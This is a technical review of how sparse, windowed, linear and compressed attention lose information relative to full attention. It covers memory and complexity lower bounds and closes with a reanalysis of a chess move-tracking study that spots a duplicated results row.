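With 1,000 keys, the bound is much lower for dropping 949 irrelevant keys than for dropping the one relevant key, which is a sensible ranking. With 100,000 keys, the ranking reverses. The bound is now near zero for dropping the relevant key and close to the largest possible error for keeping only that key and 50 others. The bound is still correct, because it limits the distance from full attention's output, which now contains very little of the relevant value.

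### Dilution

The relevant key's weight fell even though its score stayed the same, because each additional key adds a positive term to the softmax denominator. This effect is called dilution. To keep 75% of the weight among 100,000 keys, the relevant key would need a score of 12.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that, in general, its lead over the other keys' scores has to grow with the logarithm of the number of keys.

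Gollapudi and colleagues observed the effect in their document-finding model. As they enlarged the collection to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one dataset, the model named the right document for only 0.2% of questions, although individual heads still ranked it first more often than that. Scaling the attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size and letting some layers attend only to selected documents raised this to 20.0%. Restricting attention improved on full attention here, though the model had trained on only 256 documents at a time.

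Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, analyse when this should happen. In their model, one token carries a signal and the rest carry noise. The signal token can rank among the top few scores long before full attention gives it much weight. Keeping only the top scores then helps if the task is to retrieve that token's value, and hurts if the task is to average over all tokens. A controlled experiment showed this switch, but on real retrieval and aggregation tasks the difference between top-score and full attention did not change sign as predicted.

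Dilution doesn't always matter. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can map the values of irrelevant tokens to directions that it then discards. The relevant part of the output shrinks, but a later normalization step can restore its size.

A heat map of attention weights with a few bright spots is weak evidence that a few keys are enough, because the dim spots can add up to most of the mass. Yang and Li calculate that if scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, as in a freshly initialized model, retaining 90% of the mass takes 61% of the keys. With a standard deviation of 3, it takes 4%. They also prove that a fixed number of keys is enough at every length if the ranked scores fall faster than the logarithm of the rank, and that the number must grow if they fall more slowly. But the condition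 has to hold at every rank, which can't be checked on a short text. When Yang and Li predicted the number needed at 128,000 tokens from a profile fitted at 4,000, they were off by a factor of more than 1.5.

Longer texts also push useful keys down the ranking. Mudarisov and colleagues show that if $K$ of $N$ keys are useful and each of the others has a probability $p$ of outscoring the weakest useful one, a selector has to keep $K+(N-K)p$ keys on average to include all the useful ones. With five useful keys and a probability of 1%, that is about 15 of 1,000 keys but about 1,005 of 100,000. When they put up to 4,000 tokens of background text around a fixed supporting fact, the fact's tokens fell in the ranking. In several models, they had to keep substantially more tokens to preserve the answer.

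### Attention sinks

Softmax weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so some tokens must receive weight regardless. In many models, much of it goes to the first few tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these tokens attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gave its first token 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

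Xiao and colleagues ran trained models on long books, first caching only the most recent tokens, then also keeping the first four tokens of the text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Model and cache size | Recent tokens only | First four tokens plus recent ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B, 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 |
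| Pythia-12B, 2,048 | 21.62 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B, 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 9.59 |

Keeping the four initial tokens in a 1,024-token cache reduced Llama-2-13B's perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

The error formula shows that removing a token can cause a large error even when the token has no useful content. Suppose a sink has 83% of the weight and a value vector close to zero. Full attention then returns about 17% of the weighted average of the other values. Removing the sink from the cache also removes its term from the softmax denominator, so the other tokens get all the weight and the output vector becomes almost six times too long. Keeping that term in the denominator would leave the other weights unchanged and avoid this error.

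When a plain window is applied to a trained model, most of the measured error may therefore come from losing the sinks. Repeating the test with the first few tokens kept would show how much. DeLise and Cromelin's cache discarded those tokens, which may explain some of the failures in their longest test. Truncation, which recomputes everything from the recent tokens, is less vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues found that it works well, presumably because whichever token now comes first can serve as the sink.

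Changes to the architecture can also reduce sinks. Rizwan and colleagues report that a learned gate, which lets a head return almost nothing, cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. They did not see the effect in their own models, which had only about a million parameters.

### Selecting and evicting by score

A selector can choose tokens for each query instead of using positions fixed in advance. Software reads memory in blocks, so most selectors choose blocks of neighbouring tokens. A common method averages the keys in each block, compares the query with each average, and computes exact attention over every token in the best-matching blocks.

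A selector that ranks blocks by their average key can miss a block with a single high-scoring token. For example, if one key in a block of 16 scores 8 and the others score 0, the average key scores 0.5. If all 16 keys in another block score 1, their average also scores 1, so the selector chooses the second block. But the exponentials of the scores add up to 2,996 in the first block and only 43 in the second, so the selector skips the block that would get almost 70 times as much attention.

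Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, tested such a selector on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The selector kept the first token, the latest 64 tokens and two blocks of 16. In the three layers examined, it retained 89% to 95% of the attention mass, almost as much as the best possible choice of blocks. In a separate test, the model found a planted fact in 8 of 45 trials with the selector and in 27 with full attention. The missing tenth or so of the mass can include the fact that a question asks about. The first token and the latest 64 alone accounted for 69% to 85% of the mass, so a high total is weak evidence that the selector found the right distant block.

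Averaging over layers or heads can mislead in the same way. Li and Lee found that when a selector read 5% of the cache, most layers retained nearly all their attention mass, but a few lost much of it. *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) traces failures to a small number of heads in which the selector misses the needed block. Choosing the same number of blocks by their exact attention mass brought accuracy close to that of full attention, within the lengths the models were built for. But in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), exact scoring restored full accuracy on one retrieval task with 512,000 tokens and barely changed accuracy on another.

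The values give a tester further information. *POEM* (2026) rewrites the error as a sum over the removed blocks, where $m_b$ is a block's share of the attention and $\bar v_b$ its average value:

$$o_{\text{full}}-o_{\text{restricted}}=\frac{1}{1-d}\sum_{b\ \text{removed}} m_b\,(\bar v_b-o_{\text{full}})$$

Dropping a block with a large attention weight causes no error if the block's average value equals the output, so *POEM* ranks blocks by their weight times the distance between their average value and the output. The errors from dropping different blocks can also cancel. *ClusterAttention* (2026) reduces the error by keeping an average key and value for each excluded group of tokens.

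Selection leaves the whole cache in memory, and finding the best blocks takes time. In Ruiz Williams's timings for one query over 131,000 tokens, full attention took 2.14 milliseconds. Selecting the blocks and attending to them took 0.69 milliseconds, of which attention took only about 0.01. Measuring the speed-up with the blocks already chosen would therefore greatly overstate it.

Eviction saves memory, but it requires predicting which tokens will be relevant to later queries. H2O, a well-known method, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, so a fact that nothing has referred to yet ranks low. Ruiz Williams simulated H2O with 97 positions per head, and the model found none of 30 planted facts. It found 9 when positions were chosen using the current query, and 17 with full attention.

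### Hashing, random features and linear attention

Reformer, a transformer design from 2020, finds similar queries and keys by hashing. It takes several random directions and their opposites, and assigns each vector to the bucket of the direction it most closely aligns with. Tokens attend mainly within their bucket, so the dropped mass is the attention weight of the keys that land in other buckets. If a relevant key has a 70% chance of sharing the query's bucket, one round of hashing misses it 30% of the time, and four independent rounds all miss it 0.8% of the time. Reformer also uses the same vector as query and key, so a standard trained model can't use this method without further training.

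Performer, also from 2020, drops no tokens and estimates all the weights. With the usual scaling already included in $q$ and $k$, it relies on the identity

$$e^{q\cdot k}=\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\phi_\omega(q)\,\phi_\omega(k)\right],\qquad \phi_\omega(x)=e^{\omega\cdot x-\|x\|^2/2}$$

where $\omega$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Averaging over $m$ draws of $\omega$ gives an estimate. Each term is a product of one factor from the query and one from the key, so the model can add up the keys' factors once instead of comparing every query with every key.

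When a score is high, an accurate estimate requires a very large $m$. With independent draws, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true value, is $(e^{\|q+k\|^2}-1)/m$. For a score of 1, $\|q+k\|^2$ is at least 4, and an error of about 10% requires at least 5,400 draws. For a score of 8, it is at least 32, and the same accuracy requires at least about $8\times10^{15}$ draws. Performer chooses random directions at right angles to one another, which reduces the error somewhat, but its estimates are still worst for a single strongly matching key.

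Linear attention replaces the exponential with a simpler function $\phi$ and trains the model to work with it. Each new token updates a matrix $S$ and a vector $z$ of fixed size:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)v_t^\top,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad o_t=\frac{S_t^\top\phi(q_t)}{\phi(q_t)\cdot z_t}$$

A query that matches one stored key also retrieves some of the other keys' values, unless those keys' $\phi$ vectors are at right angles to the query's. As Rizwan and colleagues explain, the plain version can't overwrite what it has stored, so later designs add a rule for editing the memory and a gate that lets old content fade.

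Dropped mass can't measure the error of the last two methods, since neither drops a token. One can instead estimate their error by giving the same queries, keys and values to the method and to full attention, then comparing the outputs. *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values* (2026) also compares outputs for sparse attention, on the grounds that retained mass alone doesn't show whether the output is right.

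### Errors over many layers and steps

An error in one layer changes the queries, keys and values of the next. When a model generates text, the altered keys and values also stay in the cache and affect every later token. In *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh*, Guan, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the error inherited through the cache from the error of the current step. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems with full attention, except at the roughly 15% of steps where it was most uncertain about the next token. At those steps, they varied whether the model attended sparsely and whether earlier sparse attention had produced the keys and values of the text generated so far.

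| Earlier keys and values | Full attention at uncertain steps | Sparse attention at uncertain steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computed with full attention | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Computed with sparse attention | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Sparse attention at the current step alone lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the error inherited from earlier steps lowered it by 8.0. Calculating the dropped attention mass from full attention's queries and keys captures only the first, smaller error. The choice of steps also matters. When both errors were present at the same number of randomly chosen steps, accuracy was 81.1%.

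Ruiz Williams extends the bound to a whole network by multiplying each layer's error by the most that later layers could amplify it, then adding the results. The model's first choice of next token stays the same if every token's score changes by less than half the gap between the top two scores. The amplification factors are very hard to estimate for a real model, so the result has little use as a practical test.

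In the accompanying experiment, Qwen2-0.5B generated 128 tokens in each of 60 runs, with the selector keeping between 97 and 769 positions. Every run diverged from full attention's text within 43 tokens. But in seven of the nine settings where the selector kept at least 193 positions, the median change in perplexity on full attention's text was within 5%. Producing identical text is a much stricter test than predicting about as well, because one near-tie between tokens that goes the other way changes everything the model writes afterwards. Medians can also hide failures, such as one text of 16,000 tokens on which perplexity was still two and a half times as high as with full attention when the selector kept 769 positions.

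## Limits on what a fixed-size memory or a faster algorithm can do

Better block selection or more training can shrink many of these errors, but some can't be reduced below a certain level. A simple counting argument shows that a memory too small for a text can't reproduce it, whatever the architecture. Theorists have also derived limits on how fast any algorithm can approximate attention, but most of those limits rest on a hypothesis that OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

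### Counting histories

A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible states. If two texts leave it in the same state and the model can no longer see either text, the model will continue both in the same way. There are $v^n$ texts of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $v$, so a model that can repeat every one of them needs

$$2^b\ge v^n,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b\ge n\log_2 v$$

For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this comes to 1,000 × 15.61, or about 15,600 bits, just under two kilobytes. Adding more weights can't lower the figure, because the weights are the same whichever text the model reads.

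Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a version that allows for errors. It covers every model with a fixed-size state, including recurrent networks and linear attention. Each state leads to a single output, so the model can copy at most $2^b$ texts correctly. If all texts are equally likely, the probability of an exact copy is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^b}{v^n}=2^{-(n\log_2 v-b)}$$

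Each missing bit halves this limit. A memory of exactly 15,600 bits is about ten bits short, so it could copy at most one text in 800. The drop is steep partly because one wrong token counts as a complete failure. A memory half that size could still store the first 500 tokens, which is enough to copy half the text correctly, so a tester should also report the share of correct tokens.

The bound also applies to a sliding window or a cache with a fixed budget, since both are fixed-size memories, but it is extremely loose for them. Llama-3-70B's cache stores 2.6 million bits per token, about 168,000 times the 15.6 bits needed to identify one. By this count, 512 positions of the cache would have room for 86 million random tokens, so a lack of bits doesn't explain why a model with a cache like that fails to recall a code word.

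The bound does not apply to full attention, because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run in the original and outputs the token that came next. The lookup can fail only if a run occurs twice in the original. For 300 random letters and runs of five, the probability of a repeat is below $300^2/26^5$, or about 0.8%.

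### Copying and recall in trained models

Even a model with enough memory may fail to use it. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba (a recurrent model with a fixed-size state) and a smaller LSTM to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters each. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task, and the LSTM didn't learn it.

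In another experiment, they trained every model until it copied strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly, then tested it on longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually. A hundred random letters take only 470 bits to store, so the recurrent models probably didn't fail so early for lack of memory. More likely, they had learned a way of copying that worked only at the training lengths.

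The recurrent models did much better when the question came before the text. In one task, the models read a string, then a short run of letters from it, and had to give the letters that followed that run. The recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the run came first, they handled longer strings perfectly, because they only had to remember the run and detect it in the string. A tester can try both orders with a long document. If a model fails when the question comes last but succeeds when it comes first, it probably understood the question but did not retain the information needed to answer it.

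Jelassi and colleagues found similar gaps in pretrained models when they compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models trained on the same data. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity at each size. But when the prompt contained a phone book of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) looked up numbers more accurately than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). Average perplexity did not reveal this weakness, presumably because few tokens in ordinary text depend on such lookups.

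*Zoology* (2023) attributed most of the perplexity gap between attention and the efficient alternatives of its time to associative recall, the ability to look up a value by its key. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) reported that better recall requires a larger state and slower generation. The counting bound implies that a model needs at least $N\log_2 u$ bits of state if it must be able to answer for any of $N$ keys, each with one of $u$ equally likely values.

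The models in these comparisons are now dated. Newer recurrent designs such as Gated DeltaNet can overwrite old values, so they waste less of their state, and a poor score for the original Mamba is weak evidence about them. But their state still has a fixed number of bits, so the same bound applies.

### Text that needs fewer bits

The copying theorem assumes random tokens, the worst case for any memory. A language model can store ordinary text in far fewer bits, since it needs to record only what it fails to predict. With ideal coding, a perplexity of $p$ means an average of $\log_2 p$ bits per token. The second row below uses the perplexity of 9.59 that Llama-2-7B reached on long books in the attention-sink experiments.

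| What the memory must retain | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 15,610 |
| 1,000 tokens from a book | about 3,260 |
| 70 random ten-digit phone numbers, without the names | 2,325 |
| A chess position, after any number of moves | under 250 |
| The order of five cups, after any number of swaps | 7 |

Jelassi and colleagues tested the effect of compressibility by asking the pretrained models to copy passages of web text, both intact and with the words shuffled. Shuffling reduced every model's accuracy, but it reduced Mamba's more, and even the largest Mamba copied no shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly. This fits the idea that Mamba had relied on compression. But even on the intact text, Mamba was far less accurate than the smallest transformer, although the largest Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages.

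The values in the last two rows don't depend on the length of the input. The memory bound doesn't limit tasks with a small Markovian state. For example, a recurrent network with 250 usable bits could in principle track the legal moves in a chess game of any length. If restricted attention lowers a model's score on such a task, the cause must be something other than the memory bound, such as how the model computes its state or what it learned in training.

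### Compressing the key-value cache

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, ask how much memory an algorithm needs to reproduce the output of attention for any queries, keys and values. Suppose it must get every entry of the output right to within a fixed percentage, with a probability of at least 9/10. They prove that it then needs on the order of

$$d\cdot\min(n,e^d)$$

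bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the number of entries in a key. Once $d$ is larger than some constant times $\log n$, this becomes $nd$, which grows as fast as the cache itself. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

The proof uses attention to transmit a table. Alice has a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, filled with arbitrary 0s and 1s. She feeds each row to the algorithm as a value vector with its own key, choosing keys that are almost at right angles to one another, and then sends Bob the algorithm's memory. To read row $i$, Bob enters that row's key, multiplied by a large number, as a query. Row $i$ then scores so far above the other rows that together they receive at most $1/n$ of the weight, and the output is almost exactly row $i$. Since Bob can read any row from this single message, the memory must contain on the order of $nd$ bits, by a standard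 result.

Bob's query gives nearly all its weight to one token, so attention is extremely sparse even in the hard case. Haris and Onak conclude that sparsity alone doesn't make a cache compressible. Compression also requires identifying which tokens will matter, and an eviction method can only estimate this.

Diffuse attention is much easier to compress than sharp attention. If thousands of tokens receive about the same small weight, a random sample of their values gives a good estimate of the average. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, find that once attention can sharply retrieve individual tokens, no compression method that lacks information about future queries can uniformly beat random sampling, however redundant the cache is. A compression method tested only on summaries could therefore score well and still lose an account number needed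 to answer a later question.

Haris and Onak's theorem concerns growth rates, which leaves considerable room for savings in practice. A cache that stores keys and values as 16-bit numbers uses $32nd$ bits per head, so storing them less precisely can save a large constant factor without contradicting a bound of order $nd$. The constants in the proof are also unrealistic for current models. At 100,000 tokens, its construction of nearly perpendicular keys needs more than 1,100 entries per key even on the most lenient setting, while Llama-3-70B has 128. A more efficient construction would need fewer. The theorem also requires the algorithm to reproduce attention's output for every possible input, but testers usually check only whether the model still gives the right answer.

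### How fast an algorithm can approximate attention

Keeping the whole cache avoids the memory bound, but the model then has to find the relevant entries. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that whether attention can be approximated quickly depends on the size of the scores. Alman and Song consider $n$ queries and keys with $d$ entries each, where $d$ is on the order of $\log n$ and every entry is between $-B$ and $B$. They divide each dot product by $d$, so every score lies between $-B^2$ and $B^2$. If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, their algorithm approximates attention in $n^{1+o(1)}$ steps, slightly more than linear time, with an error that shrinks as a power of $n$. The algorithm replaces the exponential with a low-degree polynomial, which lets it add up the keys' contributions once for all queries, much as Performer does.

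But with such small scores, no token can get much of the attention weight in a long context. If all scores lie between −3 and 3, a single one of 100,000 tokens can get at most 0.4% of the weight. Between −6 and 6, it can get up to 62%. The fast algorithm therefore covers diffuse attention but not the sharp retrieval that copying and recall depend on. *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues) reports that real models rarely satisfy the algorithm's limit on the entries.

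Alman and Song proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds and $B$ is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, no algorithm for attention can guarantee an error below $n^{-C}$, for some constant $C$, in "truly subquadratic" time, meaning $n^{2-q}$ steps for some fixed $q>0$. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $m$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses with at most $k$ variables each. Trying every setting takes $2^m$ steps. According to SETH, for each $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)m}$ steps.

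An error of $n^{-C}$ may be far smaller than anyone needs. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to any useful accuracy. If values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, and under SETH no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee anything better. The proof encodes two sets of vectors as queries and keys, so that close vectors get high scores, and adds dummy keys whose scores fall between those of close and distant pairs. The output shows whether attention went to a real key or to the dummies, which reveals whether any pair is closer than a chosen distance. A fast approximation of attention would therefore give a fast way to find nearly the closest pair.

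Haverbeck and colleagues also considered an algorithm that keeps the full cache, can take any polynomial amount of time to organise it, and must then find a small set of keys that hold a fixed share of the attention. SETH implies that no algorithm can always find such a set in truly less than linear time per query, even if a single key is guaranteed to hold that share. Selecting tokens from a full cache avoids the memory bound, but in the worst case it would still require searching nearly the whole cache.

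*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves a result about a task instead of about attention, so it covers every architecture. The input is $n$ documents, each reduced to a list marking which keywords it contains, and the task is to find the most similar or least similar pair. Under SETH, no truly subquadratic model can do this for all inputs, even when the lists are only slightly longer than $\log n$ for the least similar pair, or somewhat longer for the most similar. A transformer with a single attention unit can decide whether any pair is above or below a given similarity. The task is hard because it requires considering all pairs, and 10,000 documents make about 50 million pairs. Finding the document most similar to one given document takes one pass, so the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary search question.

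### After the refutation of SETH

SETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT for every fixed $k$ in about $2^{O(m\log\log m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ steps, which for large $m$ is fewer than $2^{cm}$ for any constant $c>0$. Anthropic followed with its own proof, and a month later Cook (2026) noted a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Papers that still cite SETH to argue that fast attention is impossible are out of date.

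The reductions in these proofs remain valid, though. A fast guaranteed approximation of attention would still yield a fast algorithm for the closest-pair problem. The new k-SAT algorithm doesn't provide either one, but SETH is no longer a reason to believe that neither exists.

Some of the results also follow from a weaker assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. Two vectors of 0s and 1s are orthogonal if they have no 1 in the same place. The conjecture is that no truly subquadratic algorithm can always tell whether a list of $n$ such vectors, each with a sufficiently large multiple of $\log n$ entries, contains an orthogonal pair. SETH implies this conjecture. If the $m$ variables of a formula are split into two halves, each half has $2^{m/2}$ settings. Each setting can be written as a vector with a 1 for each clause it fails to satisfy. A setting of one half and a setting of the other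 together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, so a fast search for orthogonal pairs would also solve k-SAT quickly. Nobody has shown that the conjecture implies SETH, and a fast k-SAT algorithm need not help with arbitrary vectors.

Alman and Yu derive their document results from either assumption. They also show that one attention unit can find orthogonal pairs if each pair's score is $-3\log n$ times its dot product. The exponential of the score is then 1 for an orthogonal pair and at most $n^{-3}$ for any other pair. So computing attention to high precision in truly subquadratic time would refute the conjecture, at least for scores larger than those in Alman and Song's theorem. The lower bounds in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) also rely on orthogonal vectors and a related problem.

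It is unclear how much confidence the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture deserves. In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other standard hypotheses in the field. One held that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially quadratic time, but the new algorithm takes on the order of $n^{1.9992}$ steps. For 100,000 numbers, that exponent saves less than 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. A similar refutation of the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would remove the theoretical barrier but might not make software any faster in practice.

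Large practical gains are possible even if the quadratic barrier holds. A selector that reads 5% of the cache does a twentieth of the work at every length, although that work still grows quadratically. Real queries and keys also have structure that a fast method can exploit, and Haverbeck and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out methods that work well on typical inputs.

Haris and Onak prove, without relying on any hypothesis, that a method that decides which keys to read before seeing any data must read on the order of $n$ of them for the last token to guarantee a good approximation. Otherwise, it could skip a single important key and have no means of detecting the omission. This limit applies to every fixed pattern, including a sliding window. The theorem doesn't cover a selector that looks at the query first, but that step takes time, and in Ruiz Williams's test it took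 up nearly all of the selector's time.

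## Measuring the loss when the state is hidden: chess from move lists

Restricted attention can lower a model's score even on a task whose state easily fits in memory. Chess is useful for studying why, because a program can check every answer against the rules. The main study of this kind is still by Toshniwal and colleagues, who conclude that transformers' success at the task "is dependent on access to the entire game history". Their procedure is worth copying, but their results support a weaker conclusion.

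### The procedure

A hidden-state test requires a true state that can be computed from the input, and in chess a program can compute it by replaying the moves. For a study included in Toshniwal's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, the team took a public collection of about 2.9 million games and removed duplicates, games with fewer than 10 moves and games with more than 150, counting each player's turn as one move. They drew 200,000 training games from the remaining games, with subsets of 50,000 and 15,000, and reserved another 50,000 for questions about the board.

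The games are in UCI notation, which gives the start and end squares of each move but not the piece. To continue correctly after "f1", the model has to work out from the earlier moves that the piece there is a bishop and therefore can't go to f3.

As a baseline with full attention, the team trained a transformer with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. They trained it from scratch, so it could learn about chess only from the lists of moves. They then trained four alternatives on the same games. One was the same transformer with attention limited to the last 50 tokens, which cover 25 moves. The others were Reformer, which uses hashing; Performer, which uses random features; and an LSTM.

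Each model is tested under the conditions it was trained in, so the comparison avoids mismatch loss, which is the damage from restricting a model trained with full attention. Any remaining gap is capability loss, which persists even when a model is trained with the restriction.

After training, each model receives the beginning of a game plus one extra token, and its most probable next token counts as its answer. The test uses four types of prompt. In the thesis's example, the game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and White's next move is f1b5.

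| Task | Extra token | Move actually played | Legal answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destination of the piece that moves next | f1 | b5 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| Destination of another movable piece | f3 | none | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
| Location of the piece that moves next | B (bishop) | f1 | f1, c1 |
| Location of another movable type of piece | N (knight) | none | f3, b1 |

The prompts in the two location tasks include a piece letter, which UCI notation doesn't normally contain. So the team added piece letters to a random share of the training moves, 25% in the two smaller training sets and 15% in the largest. In the test, the only letter is the one in the prompt, so the model still has to locate the piece from a plain list of moves.

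Legal-move accuracy counts any legal answer as correct, while exact-move accuracy requires the move the player made, so it also depends on how well the model predicts the player's choice. Picking a legal destination at random matches the actual move only 19.6% of the time, so an exact-move score of 50% doesn't mean the model has lost track of half the pieces. The team also report R-precision, the share of the model's top R answers that are legal, where R is the number of legal answers. It penalizes a model that knows one legal move for a piece but not the others.

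The test used 1,000 prompts, each after 51 to 100 moves. None of the game beginnings had appeared in training, and the prompts left out pawns because pawns have few possible moves.

The last step is to sort the illegal answers into four categories. In a "syntax" error, the piece on the starting square could never reach the destination in one move, as when a rook moves diagonally, so the model has probably failed to track the piece's type. In a "path obstruction", another piece blocks the move. A "pseudo-legal" move leaves the player's own king in check. The fourth category covers destinations that no type of piece could reach from the starting square in one move.

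With 15,000 training games, the full-attention baseline gave 260 illegal answers, of which 168 were syntax errors, 48 were path obstructions and 40 were pseudo-legal. Most of its mistakes therefore came from failing to track which piece was on the starting square. Including piece letters in training raised its legal-move accuracy from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games, the letters made no clear difference (97.7% without them, 97.0% with them), so the model could learn to track the pieces from the moves alone.

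### The published comparison

Toshniwal reports these accuracies for the destination of the piece that moves next, in percent:

| Model | Legal, 15,000 games | Legal, 50,000 | Legal, 200,000 | Exact, 15,000 | Exact, 50,000 | Exact, 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 42.2 | 52.0 |
| 50-token window | 69.5 | 86.0 | 95.8 | 23.1 | 35.8 | 51.6 |
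| Reformer | 71.0 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 24.8 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| Performer | 65.4 | 89.2 | 95.8 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 51.6 |
| LSTM | 60.2 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 20.9 | 32.0 | 45.2 |
| LSTM, piece letters in training | 59.5 | 77.5 | 92.8 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 46.0 |

Full attention is best in every column. The window lowers legal-move accuracy by 4.5 points with 15,000 games and 6.9 points with 50,000. With 200,000 games the loss appears to shrink to 1.9 points, but the figure used to calculate it is doubtful.

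### A duplicated row

With 200,000 games, the window and Performer have the same scores on all five measures:

| Model | Legal, next piece | R-precision, next piece | Legal, other piece | R-precision, other piece | Exact move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 97.7 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 52.0 |
| 50-token window | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 82.7 | 51.6 |
| Performer | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 82.7 | 51.6 |

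It is hard to believe that the two architectures tied on all five of these measures, to a tenth of a point, when they differed by 3 to 4 points of legal-move accuracy on each of the smaller sets of games. Two similar models could easily tie on one measure, but no other two models trained on the same set of games share even one score.

For Performer trained on 200,000 games, Toshniwal and colleagues list 8, 18 and 16 errors in the three main categories. That makes 42 errors in 1,000 prompts, or an accuracy of exactly 95.8%, so the numbers belong to Performer. Someone probably copied them into the window's row by mistake. The thesis repeats both rows, so it isn't an independent check. The window's true score might still be close to 95.8%, but until someone reruns the model, the study isn't good evidence that the loss from using a window falls to 1.9 points with more data.

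### How large the gaps are

With $n$ prompts and accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the gap between two models is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

if the two models' errors are independent. Applying this to the published accuracies gives the following gaps below full attention in points of legal-move accuracy, each with one standard error:

| Model | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
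| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50-token window | 4.5 ± 2.0 | 6.9 ± 1.4 | doubtful |
| Reformer | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 6.5 ± 1.4 | 9.7 ± 1.1 |
| Performer | 8.6 ± 2.0 | 3.7 ± 1.3 | 1.9 ± 0.8 |
| LSTM | 13.8 ± 2.1 | 19.1 ± 1.6 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |

The window's loss is about five standard errors with 50,000 games, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. With 15,000 games, the loss is a little over two standard errors. The difference between 4.5 and 6.9 points is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show that the loss grew.

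These standard errors are probably somewhat too large. All the models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same difficult positions, so the difference between them is more stable than the formula assumes. In the extreme case, the window model would make every mistake the baseline makes, plus 45 more, and the standard error with 15,000 games would be 0.7 points instead of 2.0. Calculating the right value would require knowing which prompts each model got wrong, and the published results only include totals.

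These calculations also don't cover variation in training. A transformer retrained with a different random seed will get a somewhat different score, and that difference could account for much of a gap of two or three points. The published comparison gives one score per model and no spread across seeds.

### What the window hides

The prompts come after 51 to 100 moves, so the earliest move is about 100 to 200 tokens back. A 50-token window covers a quarter to half of the game, but 12 stacked layers with that window can relay information over 588 tokens, more than the longest game in the data.

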